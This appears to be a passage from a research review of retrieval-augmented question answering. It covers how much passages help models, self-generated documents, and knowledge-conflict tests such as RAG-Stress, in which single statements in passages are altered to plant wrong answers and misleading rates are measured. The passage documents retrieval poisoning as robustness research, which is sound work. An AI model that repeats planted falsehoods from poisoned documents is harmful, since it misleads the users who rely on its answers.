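The compute multiplier is how many times more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without retrieval. Fang and colleagues estimated it from a curve fitted to the closed-book scores. It averages 4.9 and is lowest for the largest model, and they conclude that retrieval has diminishing returns as models grow. The gain in points also shrinks, from 11.9 to 5.5.

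However, searching their own training data removed the same share of the models' errors at every size, even though the largest model made fewer than half as many errors as the smallest. The largest model had gone through the Wikipedia part of its training data more than three times.

Retrieval gave the smaller models access to some text that they had not been trained on, so Fang and colleagues reconstructed the exact training text of the 6.4-billion-parameter model and searched only that. The model's score rose from 48.7% to 58.6%, a gain 83% as large as the one from searching everything. Removing documents that shared long runs of words with MMLU questions made little difference, so leaked test questions do not explain the result either.

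Answer format is also an unlikely explanation, since multiple-choice answers leave little room for differences in wording. But the passages may have done more than restore facts. Retrieval had a larger compute multiplier in science and mathematics (6.2 on average) than in the humanities (2.5), and Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may help partly by giving the model more processing. Meaningless filler had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash in Gekhman and colleagues' tests of reasoning.

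SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, is closer to NQ. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.5% on it without passages and 74.0% with them. Meta has not published Llama's training data, but Fang and colleagues think it overlaps substantially with the text they searched. Wikipedia contains more than 70% of SimpleQA's answers.

The score also depended on how the Wikipedia pages had been converted to text. Llama scored 59.1% with a standard conversion of Wikipedia from June 2025 and 69.0% with one from the same month that kept more of the tables and information boxes. The usual 2018 Wikipedia collection has no tables or information boxes.

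### Separating old text from new

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* compares seen and unseen text more systematically. The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. At test time, each model received five passages from a searchable store. In the main condition, the store held only text kept out of training. For the three largest sizes, the researchers also tried a store drawn from the model's own training data.

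They measured the perplexity of the reference answer, which shows how unlikely the model finds that answer. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of the answer and higher if it is not. For a model with *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *R* tokens in the store, they fitted the formula

L(*N*, *D*, *R*) = P(*N*, *D*) − C · (*N* / 10⁹)^(−δ) · (*D* / 10*N*)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η*R* / 10⁹)

P(*N*, *D*) is the perplexity without passages, which falls as the model and its training data grow. The second term is the improvement from passages. Passages help larger models less if δ is positive, and they help models with more training per parameter less if ζ is positive.

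On NQ, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. Tripling a model's size while keeping the training tokens per parameter constant would cut the improvement by almost half. Doubling the training tokens for a model of fixed size would cut it by about 16%. Across nine question sets, the formula predicted results with an average error of 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler formula in which passages help every model equally.

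The researchers call the improvement from previously seen text the "access benefit" and the additional improvement from unseen text the "novelty premium". For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the access benefit made up 72–92% of the total improvement. The novelty premium was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training per parameter increased.

These percentages combine results from several question sets, including NQ but not TriviaQA, and some of the sets test common sense or school science. The percentages also measure perplexity, which can improve greatly without producing any more right answers. For example, if a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5%, perplexity improves greatly, but a model that gives another answer a probability of 20% will still answer wrongly.

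On six multiple-choice sets, larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from passages, although smaller ones mostly improved more in perplexity. The researchers left NQ out of this analysis because exact match hardly changed.

Fang and colleagues found that gains shrink as models get larger, which seems to conflict with this result, but their smallest model was twice the size of the largest one here. The gain in accuracy may grow with model size at first, as models learn to use a passage, and then shrink as they need it less. The nanochat results on NQ fit this pattern, with gains of about 2 points at 561 million parameters and 24 to 32 points at around 2 billion.

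The size of the store is another reason not to read the 72–92% as the share of forgotten facts that passages restored. In the median case, a store with one token per model parameter produced 91% of the largest improvement. For the 1-billion-parameter model with the most training, that store is 1% the size of the training data. A random sample of web text that small probably lacks the answers to most NQ questions. Much of the improvement in perplexity may therefore come from passages that are on the right topic but do not state the answer. The researchers noticed many such passages when they read through the search results.

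Some passages did supply the missing detail. One model, asked when anyone was last on the moon, answered "200 years ago" without passages and 1972 with text about the Apollo missions. The second answer might still not count as correct under exact match, because *NanoKnow* lists the reference answer as "December 1972".

### Passages that models write for themselves

Testing a model with passages from its training data cannot show whether it had failed to store a fact or only failed to recall it. Passages the model writes itself come closer to separating these two failures. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT write a background document for each question and then answer with that document in the prompt, a method they call GenRead. The table gives zero-shot exact-match scores with different sources of text.

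| Text given to InstructGPT | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 |
| Its own document (GenRead) | 28.0 | 59.0 |
| BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 |
| DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 |
| Google | 28.8 | 58.8 |

On Natural Questions, giving InstructGPT a document it had written itself raised its score by 7.1 points, almost as much as the 8.2 points gained from text retrieved by DPR. On TriviaQA, its own document raised the score by 1.5 points, while text retrieved by DPR or BM25 lowered it.

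Yu and colleagues think that writing a document helps the model recall more of what it knows because the task resembles its training, which was to continue ordinary text. Answer format may also explain the gain. Most of zero-shot InstructGPT's correct answers on NQ failed exact match in Kamalloo and Dziri's test, and a short document gives the model a phrase to copy. The smaller gain on TriviaQA, where scoring is more lenient, fits this explanation, but InstructGPT may simply have recalled more TriviaQA answers at the first attempt.

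Passages retrieved by DPR and passages written by InstructGPT gave similar gains, but they may have corrected different questions. With a fine-tuned reader of 3 billion parameters, retrieved passages gave 50.1% on NQ, generated documents 45.6%, and the two together 54.0%. On TriviaQA, the scores were 66.3%, 71.6% and 74.3%. Each source seems to have supplied information the other lacked, although the combined prompt probably also contained more text.

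Generated documents can also be easier to use. Yu and colleagues selected questions for which both the retrieved and the generated documents contained the answer. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned reader answered 80.2% of them correctly from DPR passages and 86.8% from the best generated documents. On NQ, the scores were nearly equal, at 63.1% and 64.0%. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, DPR returned a passage about games at a sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, from which the reader had to infer the answer. The document InstructGPT generated gave the answer explicitly.

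*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* includes worked examples in its prompts, so the recited passages should help less with answer format. With five examples, reciting a passage before answering raised NQ scores by 2.9 to 4.4 points for PaLM, UL2, OPT and Codex. But the comparison was uneven, because the recitation score came from a majority vote over 20 recited passages, while the direct score came from a single answer.

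The paper's error analysis on TriviaQA suggests that the vote mattered a great deal. With a single recitation, UL2 answered correctly 45.7% of the time and OPT 42.6% of the time. Both figures are about 3 points below the models' scores without recitation, so recitation improved accuracy only with the vote.

Reciting may still have helped. The recitations were sampled randomly, which tends to make single answers worse but provides the variety that voting needs. A fair comparison would have used a vote over 20 direct answers. On HotpotQA, the paper does compare recitation with another 20-sample method, which had the model write out reasoning steps. PaLM scored 26.5% with recitation and 23.7% with reasoning, so the recited text helped somewhat there.

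### Passages written by another model

Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT write roughly ten documents for each question and gave these documents to all five models in their study, including ChatGPT itself.

| Model | NQ, closed-book | NQ, ChatGPT's documents | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, ChatGPT's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 11.2 | 32.6 | 36.2 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA2 | 16.6 | 33.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
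| Davinci003 (GPT-3.5) | 27.2 | 34.0 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| ChatGPT | 33.4 | 32.2 | 69.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 34.4 | 75.8 | 66.4 |

With these documents, all five models scored 32–34% on NQ and 62–67% on TriviaQA, close to or a little below ChatGPT's closed-book scores. Their answers seem to have come mostly from what ChatGPT had learned in training. LLaMA2, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, lacked much of that information, and its NQ score doubled. GPT-4 could already answer more TriviaQA questions than ChatGPT, and its TriviaQA score fell by 9.4 points with ChatGPT's documents.

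ChatGPT gained nothing because its documents contained only what it could already produce. Its 1.2-point loss on NQ is six questions out of 500, and its F1 score rose from 45.3 to 47.4.

Yet InstructGPT had gained 7.1 points on NQ from passages it wrote itself. The closed-book prompts may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues' prompt asked for a short phrase and gave examples, so passages had less room to improve the format of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT was also a newer model and may have recalled more facts without first writing about them.

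ChatGPT's documents contained a reference answer for 59.1% of NQ questions, while its direct answers were correct under exact match for 33.4%. Much of this gap could be due to wording, since human graders in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* accepted 63.0% of ChatGPT's closed-book answers to a slightly different set of NQ questions. Some of the documents must also have contained the right words by chance, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT knew many facts it failed to use when answering directly.

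ChatGPT answered more often when given its own documents, even though these had not made its answers more accurate in the main test. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues told the model to reply "Unknown" if it could not answer. It did so on 57.4% of NQ questions without passages but on only 7.4% with its own documents.

LLaMA2 scored the same on NQ with ChatGPT's documents as with dense retrieval, although the retrieved passages contained the answer more often (for 80.5% of questions). On TriviaQA, it scored 4.4 points higher with ChatGPT's documents, even though the two sources contained the answer about equally often. Ren and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's documents were more concise and closer to the question. For a small model, this can make up for a lower chance of containing the answer.

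### Missing facts, recall failures and answer format

A passage can raise a score by supplying a fact the model never stored, helping it recall one it did store, or helping it give a known answer in a form the scoring accepts. An experiment in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. It tested two models on 1,024 NQ questions with five worked examples and different sources of text.

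| Text in the prompt | UL2, exact match | Codex, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 31.5 |
| The model's own recitations, with a vote | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| Top BM25 passage | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| NQ's long answer | 41.0 | 49.3 |

Supplying the oracle passage, which here is NQ's long answer, improved UL2's score by 30.9 points, while supplying the model's own recitations improved it by 4.0, or 13% as much. For Codex, the gains were 17.9 and 4.4 points, so recitations helped 25% as much. Recitations cannot add facts that are not already in the model's weights, so their gains must come from better recall, better answer format or the vote.

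The remaining gain from the oracle passage is harder to attribute to one cause. Some of it comes from facts the models never stored, and some from stored facts they failed to recall when reciting. NQ's passage may also have supplied the exact wording of the reference answer. The higher share for Codex is consistent with recall failures causing more of a stronger model's errors, as Calderon and colleagues found in newer models.

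Codex also gained more from its own recitations than from the top BM25 passage, which added only 1.8 points. The oracle passage added ten times as much as the BM25 passage, so Codex could gain much more from passages on these questions than the BM25 result alone suggests.

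## Passages altered to support a false answer

Suppose a model can answer without a passage that the United States fought Germany in the First World War. If it also answers "Germany" when given a passage that says so, the answer could have come from the passage or from the model's weights. Researchers can separate the two by changing the answer in the passage. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives unaided.

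*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) includes a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered version replaces Germany with Taiwan.

| Passage | Model's answer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Germany | memory or passage |
| Altered | Germany | memory |
| Altered | Taiwan | passage |
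| Altered | France | neither |

Altered passages therefore give a fairly direct estimate of how often a model follows what it reads, which the gain cannot provide.

### Early tests with swapped names

Longpre and colleagues used software to find NQ questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, picked at random from the dataset. They then tested T5 models that they had fine-tuned on NQ, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their main measure is the memorization ratio:

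M_R = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

Here *p*_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and *p*_s is the share on which it gives the substitute.

On Natural Questions, the model kept the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the altered passage's substitute answer more than half the time. In the remaining cases, it gave a third answer. For example, when it was asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage in which "Chile" had replaced "The Crazy Chicken", it answered "the oiled bird".

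Larger models relied more on memorized answers. On questions from the training set, and on new questions whose answers appeared in that set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). Models trained with poorly matched passages tended to ignore the altered ones, but models trained with passages that always contained the answer almost never did. Adding altered passages to the training data also cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

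Most of the memorized answers in these tests came from fine-tuning. Before that fix, the ratio was 27.1% on development questions whose answers appeared in the training set and only 1.5% on the others. The results therefore provide little evidence about facts that a model picks up from general text. Not every fine-tuned system behaved this way. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on NQ and 8.5% on TriviaQA for FiD trained with many passages per question.

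Prompted models gave different results again. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) used NQ questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly closed-book. Given a passage altered to support a substitute answer, the model switched to that answer 85.4% of the time and kept its own 4.5% of the time. In a comparison of two other GPT-3 models, the larger one switched more often, the opposite of the pattern in T5. The 175-billion-parameter model switched on 57.9% of questions and the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 40.0%.

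But the prompt held 16 worked examples with altered passages and substitute answers, which showed the model that the passage should win. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave one GPT-3.5 model altered NQ passages under different prompts and calculated the memorization ratio, in percent:

| Prompt | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
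|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| With an instruction to use the passage | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Passage presented as Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

The "Bob" prompts present the passage as something Bob said and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The model cannot work that out from general knowledge, so it has more reason to use the passage. Adding examples with true passages made the model rely more on its memory, perhaps because the passage and memory agree in these examples, so they don't show which to follow when the two conflict. The ratio measuring the same model's reliance on memory ranged from 3.0% to 53.3% depending on the prompt, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

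### How RAG-Stress works

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It covers fifteen systems and three main question sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA. Seven systems are models that companies offer through an online interface (API models), four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four are agents trained by reinforcement learning to search. The researchers turned off live search and gave every system fixed passages.

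Each system first answers every question closed-book. The researchers then change one statement in a supporting passage so that it backs a chosen wrong answer of the same type. The misleading rate covers only the questions the system got right closed-book:

misleading rate = known questions answered with the planted answer / all known questions

If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, then gives the planted answer to 16 of those 80 when shown the altered passages, its misleading rate is 20%. A reply that contains both the true and the planted answer doesn't count. The measure is narrower than the loss rate for ordinary passages, which includes any wrong answer to a question the system answered correctly closed-book.

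Every system is tested under two instructions. The strict one tells the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive one tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". In one run, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" both closed-book and with the true passage. When the passage was altered to support "Uncharted", the model still answered "Tomb Raider" under the permissive instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

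The researchers also placed the altered statement at the beginning, middle or end of its passage, keeping the order of the documents fixed.

### Results on TriviaQA

The table gives each system's misleading rate, averaged over the three positions. The last column shows accuracy on all the questions with unaltered passages, averaged over both instructions and all positions. All figures are percentages.

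| System | Type | Misled, strict | Misled, permissive | Accuracy, true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | API | 15.9 | 5.9 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | API | 19.9 | 9.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | API | 20.3 | 8.3 | 92.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | API | 22.3 | 7.5 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | API | 22.5 | 10.4 | 89.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | API | 22.6 | 13.2 | 89.1 |
| HY4-Preview | API | 29.8 | 13.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 33.5 | 22.7 | 81.3 |
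| Gemma-2-9B | open | 34.3 | 22.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | open | 38.3 | 26.0 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B | open | 42.1 | 26.4 | 76.3 |
| REDSearcher | search agent | 44.0 | 31.5 | 84.6 |
| Search-P1 | search agent | 49.0 | 39.9 | 84.3 |
| ZeroSearch-base | search agent | 49.4 | 37.4 | 80.5 |
| Search-R1 | search agent | 49.6 | 41.3 | 83.6 |

The strict instruction raised the misleading rate of every system. The average rose from 9.8% to 21.9% for the API models, from 24.5% to 37.0% for the open models, and from 37.6% to 48.0% for the search agents. The choice of system matters at least as much as the instruction, since the search agents were misled more often on average under the permissive instruction than the API models were under the strict one.

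The search agents did better than most of the open models with true passages and worse than all of them with false ones. Their training may have taught them to trust documents, which would explain both results. But the agents may differ from the open models in other ways, so the comparison does not show that search training caused the difference. The API models did best with both kinds of passage. Some of their accuracy with true passages probably came from memory, which would also have helped them reject false ones.

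With true passages, average scores under the two instructions differed by about half a point or less in all three groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the effect of the instruction.

Position made a smaller difference. These are the average misleading rates by group:

| Type | Strict: beginning | Strict: middle | Strict: end | Permissive: beginning | Permissive: middle | Permissive: end |
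|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Open models | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Search agents | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

A false statement misled models most often when it was at the end of the passage. In a separate check with 300 questions and two models, moving the statement from the middle to the end raised the misleading rate by 10.9 and 9.6 points under the strict instruction. The check found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle, or between any positions under the permissive instruction. The pattern also did not hold for GPT-5.6, whose misleading rate under the strict instruction hardly varied with position.

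The effect of the instruction is more robust. In the same 300-question check, the researchers reworded both instructions twice, and the strict versions still raised the misleading rate by 8 to 12 points.

### What a strict instruction costs and gains

A strict instruction might be worth using despite its drawbacks if it helped models correct their wrong answers when given true passages. *RAG-Stress* tests this with a separate set of 500 TriviaQA questions and two of the open models. The table shows how often an altered passage misled the model on known questions, and how often a true passage led it to the right answer on questions it had got wrong closed-book.

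| Model | Known questions | Misled by false passage, permissive → strict | Corrected by true passage, permissive → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 338 | 50.5 → 64.5 | 72.4 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 259 | 54.2 → 63.8 | 72.9 → 73.0 |

The strict instruction made both models easier to mislead and had no clear effect on how many errors they corrected. Perhaps a model without a firm answer already uses the passage under the permissive instruction, so the strict one changes only cases where the passage conflicts with a firm answer.

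A model that always copies the answer from its passage will correct nearly all its errors when the passages are true and lose nearly all its right answers when they are false, so neither model could have scored well on both columns this way. To do better, a model needs some way to judge whether the passage or its own memory is more reliable, and the permissive instruction gives it only a rough rule, which is to prefer well-known facts.

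The models gave the planted answers because of the edits. With true passages, neither model gave the planted answer to more than 0.3% of the known questions.

The same two models were misled far less often in the main test, at rates of 23% to 38%. The separate test used compressed versions of the models, different questions and short excerpts from the passages. Any of these differences could have raised the rates, so the absolute numbers are not a reliable guide to other set-ups.

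### Stronger instructions and blunter falsehoods

The wording of the strict instruction leaves some room for judgment, which Jeripity Venkata (2026) removed in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Five models answered 100 questions from PopQA, each with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

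The first three models could keep their own answers, but did so only when instructed to. In a larger test of 450 questions, GPT-5.5 received the false sentence without instructions on which source to trust and followed it 98.4% of the time. It had answered 62% of these questions correctly closed-book, so the false sentence must have changed nearly all of its correct answers.

This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6's misleading rate of about 20% on TriviaQA, under an instruction that favoured the documents. The two tests used different model versions, but also different kinds of falsehood. Each PopQA prompt stated the false answer in one direct sentence and contained nothing that contradicted it. In *RAG-Stress*, only one statement in a longer passage was false, and the rest of the passage may still have fitted the true answer. TriviaQA's questions also tend to contain hints, which can expose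 a planted answer. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time for the same model.

Models were less likely to accept a false answer about a well-known subject, at least once they had stated their own. When GPT-5.5 answered first and saw the false sentence in the next turn, it switched answers on 94.6% of questions about the least popular subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular. The gap was larger for DeepSeek V3 when it was instructed to use its own knowledge. It followed the false sentence on 76.5% of questions about obscure subjects and 39.4% of those about popular ones.

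### Artificial edits and unequal question sets

Swapping a name can make a passage implausible. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. People who checked a sample of passages with swapped names identified the substitute as the answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the true answer in the originals. The edits in *RAG-Stress* seem better. Annotators judged that 91.5% of 200 sampled TriviaQA edits supported the planted answer, kept the rest of the meaning, read fluently and did not reveal the true answer.

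An outdated article or a rumour is usually consistent from start to finish, whereas even a fluently edited passage may still contain clues to the original answer. Models might therefore follow a real falsehood more often than an artificial one. Consistent with this, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, describe earlier work in which models changed their answers more often when another language model had written the whole false passage to look convincing.

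Kortukov and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly closed-book and supplied a real passage containing the right answer, rather than artificial text. Llama2-7B kept its old answer in 1.4% of cases on NQ and 3.4% on TriviaQA, and Mixtral-8x7B did so in 1.7% and 6.2%. The models switched to the right answer in 74% to 80% of cases and to a different wrong answer in most of the rest.

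Models almost always accepted the correction in this test, but their memories were also weaker, because a model's wrong answers are often guesses. Tests with planted answers usually start from facts the model has right. In Jeripity Venkata's study, when the prompt reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier closed-book answer, it followed a false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups of questions.

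With real passages, a model was also more likely to keep its old wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the passage. Tests that swap names cannot detect this because they replace every mention of the original answer.

Each model's misleading rate covers a different set of questions, which also weakens comparisons between models. *RAG-Stress* does not list how many TriviaQA questions each of the fifteen systems knew in the main test, but it does give counts for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. GPT-5.6 knew 912 of the 1,000 English questions, and Mistral-7B knew 541.

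The difference could bias the comparison in either direction. The questions a weak model answers correctly on its own are probably easier ones, on which models are harder to mislead, so the model would look more resistant than it is. But more of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, which a passage can easily overturn. The MedQA results are slight evidence for the second effect. Llama-3-8B answered 583 of the English questions and 412 of the Chinese ones correctly on its own, and its misleading rate under the strict instruction was 41.7% in English and 48.9% in Chinese. The size of the gap between API models and open models is therefore uncertain. This bias does not affect the comparison between instructions, because each model faced the same questions under both instructions.

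### Models trained without names

Altered passages test what a model does when the text contradicts its memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) instead kept most facts out of the model's memory.

Before training, software replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for each name throughout a document. A sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace becomes one about a numbered person's birthplace, so the model can learn that people have birthplaces but not where Obama was born. Dates and numbers stayed in the text, and the software missed roughly 10–13% of names. At test time, the software replaced the names in the question and passages, then put them back into the answer.

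For each of these models, Cohen and colleagues trained an ordinary one of the same design on the same text with the names left in. They fine-tuned both on each dataset's training questions, so these are not purely prompted models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, scored 24.7% closed-book on SQuAD in its ordinary form and 1.1% without names. Cohen and colleagues did not report closed-book scores for TriviaQA. With retrieved passages, the order reversed:

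| TriviaQA test | Training tokens | Ordinary | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 passages | 2.5 billion | 49.3 | 59.5 |
| BM25 passages | 10 billion | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| BM25 passages | 20 billion | 54.6 | 65.2 |
| Optional search tool | 10 billion | 55.8 | 61.7 |

On NQ, the 10-billion-token models scored 35.7% and 44.9% with BM25 passages. When search was optional, the model without names also searched more often on TriviaQA (49% of the time, compared with 38%) and gave fewer answers that the evidence did not support.

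Cohen and colleagues suggest that stored facts may interfere with reading. An experiment that varied the share of names replaced fits this explanation. As the share rose from none to half to all, average closed-book accuracy on two tests fell from 34.1% to 20.9% to 2.9%, while accuracy on four tests with evidence rose from 43.1% to 44.5% to 48.1%.

The placeholders may also have made the passages easier for the model to read. A label such as PERSON184 shows that an entity is a person, which helps with a "who" question, and makes repeated mentions easy to match. On a fact-checking test, a model trained without names scored 89.6% when the names stayed in the test text, down from 93.8% when they were removed. Some of the TriviaQA advantage could also come from declining to answer. With BM25 passages, the model trained without names declined 17% of questions, compared with 10% for the ordinary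 model. If the scores leave out declined questions, the advantage over all questions would be about 5 points rather than 10.6.

The ordinary models in this comparison were small and trained on little text by current standards, so they had few facts to lose. A frontier model would lose far more. Removing facts after training also seems difficult, since further training on text without names lowered an ordinary model's closed-book accuracy only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

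A model without stored facts would have almost no information to check a false passage against. As it got better at using its evidence, it would presumably repeat planted answers more reliably. It would also have little information to draw on when the search finds nothing, and Cohen and colleagues expect that ordinary models may do better in that case.
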